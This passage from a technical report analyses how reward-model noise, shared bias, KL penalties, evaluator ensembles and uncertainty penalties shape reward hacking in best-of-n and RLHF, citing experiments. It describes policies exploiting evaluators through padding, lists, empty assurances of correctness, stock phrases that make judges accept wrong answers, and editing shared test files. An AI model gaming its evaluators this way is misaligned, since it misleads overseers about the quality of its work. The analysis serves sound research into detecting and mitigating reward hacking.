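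### Removing noise is different from shrinking the whole error

Selecting with a less noisy score can yield worse responses, although Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove a result that appears to rule this out. If an evaluator always selects the same share of candidates, scaling down its error never lowers the average true value of those selected, however the error is related to true value. Best-of-*n* is close to this setting, since it always keeps one response in *n*.

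But Lu and Smits scale down the whole error, which here would mean shrinking *c* and *u* together. Halving both in the padding example changes Cov(*q*, *R*) from −0.5 to 0.25 and sd(*R*) from 2 to 1, so the quality of the chosen response rises from −0.59 to 0.59. Removing only *u* leaves *c*, the harmful part of the error, at full size. Lu and Smits point out that earlier economic examples of helpful noise also added an independent component to the error instead of scaling it.

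Their result changes when developers fix the cutoff instead of the share of responses selected, for example by keeping every response that scores above 5 for later training. Less noise can then lower the average quality of the kept responses, even if the errors are unrelated to quality. For normal variables, this can happen when a noise-free filter would keep more than about 80% of responses. Noise makes such a filter keep fewer responses, and many of those it loses are only just good enough. This raises the average, but noise never reduces the total loss from the filter's mistakes when each mistake is weighted by how far the response's true quality is from the cutoff.

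### Fixed penalty and fixed distance

In KL-penalized training, the effect of noise depends on whether developers fix the price of distance, β, or the distance itself. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, express the gain under the optimal policy as a covariance over the reference policy's responses. For true quality, it is

$$\Delta q = \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(q,\; \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}]}\right)$$

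When *R* = *q* + *c* + *u*, the noise *u* multiplies the numerator by *e*^(*u*/β) and the denominator by the average of that factor. Because *u* is independent of *q* and *c*, the two cancel in the covariance, so with β fixed, the expected shift in quality is the same with or without the noise. This holds whenever the averages are finite, even if the distribution isn't normal. In the normal case, the shift is Cov(*q*, *q* + *c*)/β. With β = 1, quality rises by 1 point with the unrelated bias and falls by 0.5 points with the padding bias.

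The noise does affect how far the policy moves. The policy also comes to favor responses with lucky noise errors, which takes it away from the reference policy without changing average quality. For normal rewards, the KL divergence is Var(*R*)/(2β²). In the padding example with β = 1, it is 2 with noise and 1 without. Developers who remove the noise and then lower β until the divergence returns to its old value, *K*, get a shift of

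$$\Delta q = \sqrt{2K}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,\,q+c)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

This is the best-of-*n* formula with √(2*K*) in place of *m*ₙ. At *K* = 2, the padding bias lowers quality by 0.50 points with noise and 0.71 points without it.

A training method may hold the optimal policy's divergence constant even when developers don't change β. Group-relative advantages, for example, divide rewards by their standard deviation. If training optimizes *R*/sd(*R*) instead of *R*, the divergence is 1/(2β²) no matter how noisy the rewards are. Removing noise therefore strengthens selection for both *q* and *c*.

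These formulas describe optimal policies, which training may not reach. On summarization and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-*n* came close to the highest proxy reward possible at each distance, while policies trained with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization fell well short. The fixed-distance formula therefore describes best-of-*n* better than it describes the outcome of a particular training run.

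### When more optimization changes the sign

In the normal model, quality is proportional to √*K*, so it either keeps rising or keeps falling. The gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 rose and then fell. They described these overoptimization curves with two formulas, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

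Gao and colleagues called the second coefficient β, but this report uses γ to avoid confusion with the penalty on distance. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The α term corresponds to the straight line in the normal model, where some of the selection favors noise instead of quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the γ term mainly to extremal effects, and found that γ shrank with larger reward models.

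The sign condition helps explain why quality rises and then falls, because it depends on the responses the policy currently writes. Early in training, higher-scoring responses may usually be better, so Cov(*q*, *q* + *c*) is positive. Later, the policy may already answer most questions well, and the highest scores may go to the responses with the most padding. The covariance is then negative, and further optimization lowers quality.

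At a fixed KL divergence, removing independent noise moves the policy further along the same curve of quality against distance, because the policy no longer shifts toward responses that the noise happened to overrate. Suppose quality follows *d*(1 − 0.2*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence due to *q* + *c*, and that noise accounts for half of the total KL divergence. Removing the noise then raises quality from 1.01 to 1.20 at a total of 4, but under heavier optimization, at a total of 25, it lowers quality from 1.04 to 0, which cancels all the gains from optimization.

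Weaker optimization can offset this. With the unrelated bias, removing noise at *n* = 64 has the same effect on selected quality and systematic error as keeping the noise and raising *n* to about 700. Lowering *n* to 15 after removing the noise returns both almost to their old values. With the padding bias, lowering *n* to 13 does the same, although choosing a response at random would be better. On the curve in the previous paragraph, stopping at the peak gives a quality of 1.25. The noisy reward can reach the same peak, but at a total KL divergence of 12.5 instead of 6.25.

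It is hard to know when to stop optimizing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible courses for the true reward as optimization increases. It may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start, as in the padding example. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point, but its stated conditions are too broad. If true quality rises and falls several times as the proxy score increases, the true reward under best-of-*n* can also turn several times. The limit of one turning point holds if quality itself turns no more than once.

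Khalaf and colleagues avoid the fall by choosing a smaller *n*, or by picking one of the *n* responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. Their method for finding the best setting requires true rewards for a sample of responses, so developers can't use it with the proxy alone.

### How well the calculation fits real evaluators

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested the normal model on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored the responses, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores. The model predicts that a judge's share of the possible improvement over random choice equals the correlation between its scores and the reference scores. For responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, so the model predicted 27%, but GPT-5 achieved 21%.

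Landesberg attributes the difference to ties, non-normal tails and noise that varied with quality. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and when comparing responses to the same prompt, it gave both the same score 67% of the time. The prediction was closer for some other judges. In a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19%.

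Across all prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, mainly because both tended to be low on the same prompts. That doesn't help when choosing among responses to one prompt, so developers who use the sign condition need to measure the covariance within prompts.

More training data is the usual way to reduce noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with *n* up to 8,192. The gain grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

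Their theory implies that developers should let KL divergence grow with log *M*, because better-trained reward models can support more optimization. But it assumes that the labels are noisy reports of the true reward, without systematic error. If the labelers preferred padding, more data would make that preference easier to exploit, and allowing more KL divergence could add to the damage.

Label noise also doesn't always act like an independent *u*. Khalaf and colleagues report that reward hacking became more pronounced with 25% label noise, whereas adding independent noise at a fixed *n* should have weakened selection for any systematic error. Wrong labels may change what the reward model learns about quality, as well as adding random error to its scores. If so, cleaning the labels could reduce both *c* and *u* and help more than the calculation suggests. The normal model also fails when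 errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the highest scores may then come almost entirely from error.

Some experiments seem to support the idea that noise can protect a policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. This could happen if the more accurate models had less noise but kept a harmful bias. Another possible explanation is that they made learning too slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make learning extremely slow if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. The speed of learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy does not measure. To tell the two explanations apart,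 an experiment would have to remove noise while keeping the systematic error and the scale of the rewards fixed.

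## Averaging several evaluators

An ensemble combines several evaluators' scores into one. Averaging the scores comes close to the idealized fix in the previous section because it cancels much of the noise *u* but keeps any error *c* that the evaluators share.

Developers usually build an ensemble of reward models by training the same network several times on the same comparisons, with a different random seed each time. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. Some ensembles also vary the pretraining, which takes far more compute. Panels of language-model judges often mix models from different companies. The scores need a common scale, because a model whose scores vary twice as much has twice the influence on the average. Afrin and Shihab shift and rescale each evaluator's scores using responses set aside for this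 purpose.

Developers then take the mean, the median or the minimum of the scores. Suppose an off-topic answer deserves 1 point and five reward models give it 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 6. The mean is 2, the median is 1.1 and the minimum is 0.8, so the one large mistake badly distorts only the mean. When no model makes such a large mistake, the mean is the most precise. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the error variance with five models is 0.20 for the mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. A mistake that all the models make raises the mean, the median and the minimum equally, so none of these rules helps with it.

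### Shared and individual errors

The score from evaluator *j* is the true quality *q* plus two errors:

$$R_j = q + c + u_j$$

The shared error *c* is the same for every member of the ensemble but differs between responses, so it can change which response wins. The individual error *u*ⱼ belongs to one member. Suppose that *c* and all the individual errors are unrelated to one another, and that the individual errors have equal variance. The error of the mean score is then *c* plus the average of the *u*ⱼ. The sum of *J* unrelated errors has variance *J* Var(*u*), and dividing the sum by *J* divides its variance by *J*², so

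$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Only the second term depends on the number of evaluators. The effective number of evaluators is the number with completely unrelated errors of the same size whose mean would be equally precise:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. The effective number of evaluators stays below 1/ρ, however many the developers add. The table uses Var(*c*) = 0.25 and Var(*u*) = 1, so ρ = 0.2.

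| Evaluators | Error variance of the mean | Part due to shared error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 83% | 4.2 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 100% | 5.0 |

Five evaluators remove almost two thirds of the variance. Fifteen more remove only another 0.15, and most of the remaining error is shared.

Errors shared by every model in an ensemble can come from noise as well as misspecification. Suppose five reward models learn from the same labels, and the labelers' random mistakes happen to favor answers with headings. All five models would then overrate headings, and averaging them wouldn't remove the error, even though it is noise that a new set of labels probably wouldn't repeat. Averaging models trained on one dataset mainly removes the noise that comes from their random seeds.

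The selection formulas from the previous section still apply, with Var(*u*)/*J* in place of Var(*u*). When one response is chosen from 64, going from one evaluator to five raises its average quality from 1.56 to 1.95 with the bias unrelated to quality. With the padding bias, the same change lowers it from −0.59 to −0.76.

### How much error a search can find

The variance describes a typical response, but best-of-*n* picks the response with the highest score, which often has an unusually large error. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on that error. They assume that the tails of the mean score's error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*. For any positive number *t*, the exponential of *t* times the largest of *n* errors is at most the sum of the exponentials for all *n*. Taking averages and then logarithms gives

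$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{t\,v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at *t* = √(2 log *n* / *v*), where it equals √(2*v* log *n*). The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error, so on average the ensemble overrates its choice by at most this amount.

With 64 responses and the variances in the table, the limit is 3.22 points for one evaluator, 1.93 for five and 1.44 for an unlimited number. Averaging five evaluators over 64 responses gives about the same limit as using one evaluator over four or five responses. Searching more responses can undo this reduction, since the limit for five evaluators rises to 3.22 at about 100,000 responses.

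The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual overrating is usually well below it. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of responses with normally distributed errors, and the average overrating never exceeded 56% of the limit. They also extend the result to searches that use earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only if the errors keep equally light tails given everything the search has already found. Policy training can break that condition because it moves the policy toward responses that the evaluators overrate.

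### Two early experiments with different conclusions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) were optimistic about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They copied the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. They trained five small reward models on the same labels for 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n*, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt for the latter.

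In the main best-of-*n* experiment, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, selecting answers by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold score as *n* grew. Selecting by the minimum didn't, and neither did selecting by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which the next section covers. In reinforcement learning, using the minimum prevented a decline only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

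Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. With these 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

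They used each ensemble to choose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original policy.

| Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, median | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
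| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.3 |

Varying the pretraining helped more than varying only the fine-tuning, because models with the same pretraining shared more errors. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models chose from 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points higher on average than random summaries. Models with the same pretraining scored those choices 1.96 points higher than random summaries, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points higher. Some of that 1.68-point gain was real improvement, and some could have been error that all the models shared.

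In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, from 0.05 to 0.025, on a chatbot task with the smallest reward models, the average score given by the larger reward model fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained with a single model. It fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble of pretraining seeds.

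They also measured how the responses changed. In the training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened after training against three of its five members individually. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble couldn't correct these habits because its members all rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, and that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction there.

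The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to label the training data and to grade the policies, so they couldn't have detected any bias the small models learned from it. Their experiment was better suited to detecting the errors of individual small models, which ensembles can reduce. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, checked the policies with an outside judge and looked for specific unwanted behaviors.

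The results for the minimum support this explanation. Taking the minimum doesn't reduce an error that all the models share, so its success with noisy labels implies that the small models' scores differed on the responses whose mean score was misleading. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum was slightly better than the mean for their smallest reward models and worse for the larger ones.

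The studies also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues followed each policy over 3,000 training steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies roughly to convergence at each KL penalty. A policy partway through training may not yet have learned to exploit the errors. Too little optimization can't explain the best-of-*n* results, however, because Coste and colleagues searched through far more responses than Eisenstein and colleagues did.

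### How independent evaluators are

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with enough unbiased ensemble members, a policy trained on their average score achieves nearly the same expected true reward as one trained on the true reward itself. They treat the members as independent results of the same random training process and consider the optimal KL-penalized policy. The gap in expected true reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*J*, where *J* is the number of members, so four times as many members halve the bound on the gap. If the members share a bias, the policy's expected true reward instead approaches, at the same guaranteed rate, that of a policy trained on the biased score to which the average converges.

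The guarantee can be very weak when the KL penalty is small, because it contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2*M*/β)/β, where *M* is the largest possible size of a reward. With *M* = 2, this is about 55 at β = 1 and about 36 million at β = 0.25. The theorem therefore describes what a growing ensemble converges to, but not how many members developers need.

Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single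 judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and better weighting of the panel's votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Newer judges make fewer errors but share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. A panel of six frontier judges and five small open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.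 Adding independent judges doesn't necessarily help if they are much less accurate.

These studies measured errors on fixed sets of responses. Training is a harder test, because the policy can search for errors that the evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math problems without an answer key. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" about each solution. At first, the policy evaluated its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a much longer run, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become full of empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

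Rentschler and Roberts then added Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo as evaluators and averaged the four logarithms. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had learned ways of writing that most evaluators scored highly even when the solutions were wrong.

Averaging logarithms should have made this harder, because it gives extra weight to an evaluator that strongly rejects an answer. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 95% and the fourth assigns 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned about 30%. The policy could therefore earn a high reward only if no evaluator firmly rejected its answers. The experiment used one task and fairly small evaluators, so it doesn't show how soon a stronger panel would fail.

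Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles in a shorter search, in which five reward models chose from 32 answers to each math problem. They tried all 31 possible ensembles. The answers came from a weak model that solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. The full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. Using the mean of the five models' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, and using the minimum score did so for 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so both methods failed on most of the problems they could have gotten right.

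### Why agreement can hide a shared error

Developers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a warning that its score may be wrong. One measure of disagreement, *D*, is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. True quality and shared error appear in every score, so both cancel when the mean is subtracted. Only the individual errors remain:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

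With five members and Var(*u*) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whether Var(*c*) is 0.25 or 4, but the error variance of the mean rises from 0.45 to 4.2. High disagreement can also be a false alarm, because averaging may remove most of the errors that cause it.

The gap between the proxy reward and true quality can mislead here, as in the previous section. In the padding example, going from one evaluator to five shrinks the gap from 5.27 to 4.39 even though quality falls. Afrin and Shihab found a milder version when they audited responses from two small language models. Going from one reward model to four reduced the overrating of the chosen response by 33% and 46%, but reduced its shortfall from the best available response by only 10% and 16%. These figures are only suggestive, because both quantities were measured against another reward model and the comparison changed which models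 were in the ensemble as well as how many.

Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also create false confidence. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses, each time using ten judges' votes on 100 pairs. In up to 28% of these comparisons, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did not.

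More elaborate statistics can't solve the problem if they use only the judges' scores. Suppose all five reward models give a padded answer 6 points and a plain answer 4. The padded answer may really be better by 2 points, or it may deserve only 3 points and receive 3 extra from every model. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version. For any function *h* of the response that averages zero, adding *h* to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged:

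$$R_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h), \qquad e_j = c + u_j$$

In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove a related result for judges that respond to quality and to a bias in different proportions. In their model, quality and bias are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and each affects the panel's scores in its own pattern. Many other pairs of patterns would produce the same distribution of scores, so even an unlimited number of scores can't show which pattern represents quality.

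Stronger assumptions can make the problem solvable. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors, such as verbosity, that affect all the judges. Shin and Sala note that it relies on assumptions about the structure of the scores, such as sparsity. In the math test with 32 answers per problem, Afrin and Shihab found no clear difference between *CARE* and a plain average.

### Measuring shared error from outside the ensemble

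The obvious remedy is to compare the ensemble with a better judge, but that judge's own errors distort the comparison. Suppose the reference score is *q* + η, where η is random noise with variance τ², unrelated to the evaluators' errors. When developers subtract the reference from each evaluator's score, every measured error contains the same −η. The variance of the mean's measured error becomes

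$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e - \eta) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) + \tau^2$$

Noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share. With the five evaluators in the earlier table and τ² = 0.5, it raises the measured variance from 0.45 to 0.95. The apparent shared error triples from 0.25 to 0.75, while the disagreement among evaluators stays the same.

Errors in the reference labels could inflate the reported correlations between judges. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing up to 10% of their reference labels. The average correlation among the ten judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, so modest random label errors probably don't explain their result.

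A reference with the same bias as the ensemble has the opposite effect. If its score is *q* + *c*, subtracting it removes the shared error from the measurement and leaves only the individual errors. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking with the larger reward model than with their outside judge.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two references with errors η₁ and η₂. Developers measure the ensemble's error against each reference and calculate the covariance between the two measurements:

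$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_1) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

If the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors, the last three terms are zero and the covariance equals the true variance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, using one noisy reference gave estimates as high as 1.63, while using two gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623.

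The method depends heavily on that assumption. If both references share the ensemble's bias *c*, the formula gives 0.45 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.20 for the five evaluators, which is the individual part alone and leaves out the shared error. Two language models may well have the same bias, so Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. When they compared reward models from two families, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the rankings was a poor guide to quality there.

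Even with suitable references, a reliable limit takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the two-reference estimate into a guaranteed limit on overrating for math problems. With 80 problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs of responses.

Shin and Sala rewrite answers in ways that shouldn't affect their quality, such as changing the length or formatting, and then have the same judges score both versions. If the rewrite preserves quality, *q* cancels from the difference between the scores, leaving the judges' sensitivity to the altered feature plus noise. Their method reduces the influence of the score patterns that respond most to such changes. It beat all the other aggregation methods they tested on 11 of 12 datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a set of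 human preferences between chatbot answers, it agreed with people 64.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a plain average. It can miss biases related to features that the rewrites don't alter, and Shin and Sala tested it on fixed answers, not on a policy trained to exploit the judges.

A small amount of outside information can also help during training. When Rentschler and Roberts let the policy evaluate itself but included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts, the late collapse largely disappeared. With 10%, accuracy remained stable. Adding three more evaluators had not worked, but this method requires some questions with known answers.

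### Effects on each source of error

Averaging evaluators reduces error from noise to the extent that the noise differs between them. If they differ only in their random seeds, averaging reduces the noise from training but not the effects of random labeling mistakes they all learned from. If each evaluator had separately collected labels, those effects would differ too, and averaging could reduce them. Splitting an existing dataset is less attractive because each evaluator would have fewer examples, which is why Coste and colleagues trained every evaluator on all the data.

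Averaging several evaluators doesn't reduce a systematic error that they all share, and it strengthens selection for that error as well as for quality. If the shared error favors bad responses strongly enough, adding evaluators makes the policy worse. Neither agreement among the evaluators nor a smaller gap between proxy and true reward is evidence that this isn't happening. Averaging does help when the evaluators have different biases, because those biases partly cancel.

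How averaging affects evaluator manipulation depends on whether the same trick works on every evaluator. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases made judges accept wrong answers at average rates of 81% for Llama-3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1. Averaging these four judges' verdicts would give such a response a reward of about 0.42 on average. If an honest attempt is correct 20% of the time and the judges grade it perfectly, its average reward is only 0.20, so the trick would still yield more reward.

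Taking the minimum, which here means requiring all four judges to accept, would limit the trick's average reward to 0.06. It would also reject more correct answers. If each judge independently rejects 10% of them, all four accept only 66%. This is often worthwhile, because Egashira and colleagues found that false negatives mostly slow learning, while exploitable false positives can stop or reverse it. But the minimum doesn't help once the policy finds a response that every judge accepts, or if the policy can edit a test file or record that all the evaluators rely on.

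## Penalizing uncertainty and staying close to the reference policy

Developers can lower a response's score when evaluators disagree about it, which uses information that averaging the scores would discard. They can also leave the scores unchanged and limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, because evaluators tend to be more reliable on ordinary responses than on strange ones. Researchers call both approaches pessimism, but they rest on different assumptions. Lowering scores for disagreement helps only if evaluators disagree more about responses whose scores are too high. Limiting the policy's movement requires no estimate of where the errors are, but it restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

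### How much to subtract from an uncertain score

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution *p* instead of a single number. With five reward models, for example, each model's score gets a probability of 20%. They then imagine an opponent who replaces *p* with a less favorable distribution *Q* and pays for the change in KL divergence. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

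$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To solve this, let *Q*\* be the distribution *p* reweighted toward low rewards, with *Q*\*(*r*) proportional to *p*(*r*)e^(−*r*/β). Writing the KL divergence in terms of *Q*\* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

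The last term is zero when *Q* equals *Q*\* and positive otherwise. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If *p* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward simplifies to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The common ways of combining an ensemble's scores are special cases. As β grows, the opponent is penalized more for changing *p*, so the effective reward approaches the mean, while as β shrinks to zero it approaches the lowest score, which is worst-case scoring. Uncertainty-weighted scoring, the penalty for disagreement that Coste and colleagues tested, subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. This is the formula for normally distributed scores with λ in place of 1/(2β).

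The off-topic answer from the previous section deserved 1 point and received 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 6, for a mean of 2. Its effective reward is 1.82 at β = 10, 1.21 at β = 1 and 1.01 at β = 0.25. The normal formula does badly here because the large outlier makes the scores far from normally distributed. At β = 1 it gives −0.51, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this danger but still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, since five scores are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five members.

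The penalty comes from guarding against the worst case, not from uncertainty alone. Without the opponent, a Bayesian version of the same derivation gives β log E[e^(*r*/β)], which for a normal distribution is μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertain responses receive a bonus. Like averaging, the penalty doesn't reduce errors that the whole ensemble shares.

### When the penalty picks the worse response

Suppose a policy produces two responses. The reward models give response A different scores, but their average is right. They give response B nearly the same score because they share a bias that overrates it by about 0.7 points.

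| Response | True value | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Normal formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.680 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.895 |

Ranking by the mean selects A. Ranking by either pessimistic score selects B, whose true value is 0.8 points lower. Subtracting only 15% of the standard deviation is enough to switch the choice to B, and under the normal formula B scores higher than A at any β below 3.15.

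In training, the damage depends on how strongly developers optimize. If A and B are the only two responses and start out equally likely, then at β = 1, A's probability is 52% after training on the mean score and 45% after training on the normal formula. At β = 0.25, it is 60% with the mean score and 1% with the normal formula. A smaller β weakens the pull toward the reference policy, and in this formula it also increases the penalty on uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues use one β for both purposes only for simplicity, and developers can set the two strengths separately.

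If the standard deviations are swapped, the models agree about A and disagree about B. A still has the higher mean score, but by only 0.1 points. If B's mean score were 1.1, B would rank first by mean score, but A would still rank first by both pessimistic scores. With the original means and β = 0.25, the penalty raises A's share after training from 60% to more than 99%.

The best-of-*n* calculation gives a general condition. Suppose developers subtract λ*s* from the score *R*, where *s* is the uncertainty, and treat *s* as jointly normal with quality and score. For a small penalty, the expected quality of the chosen response changes at the rate

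$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{chosen}}]\,\Big|_{\lambda=0} = -\,m_n\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,s \mid R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

The covariance is between quality and uncertainty among responses with the same score. The penalty helps if the more uncertain of two equally scored responses is usually worse, and hurts if it is usually better, as with A and B. Even careful calibration on noise can't settle which case applies, because that depends on where the evaluator is systematically wrong.

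### Does uncertainty show where the reward is wrong?

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly states the necessary assumption that some increasing function of the measured uncertainty bounds the average size of the reward error. If this is true, low uncertainty guarantees a small error, and a response like B can't exist.

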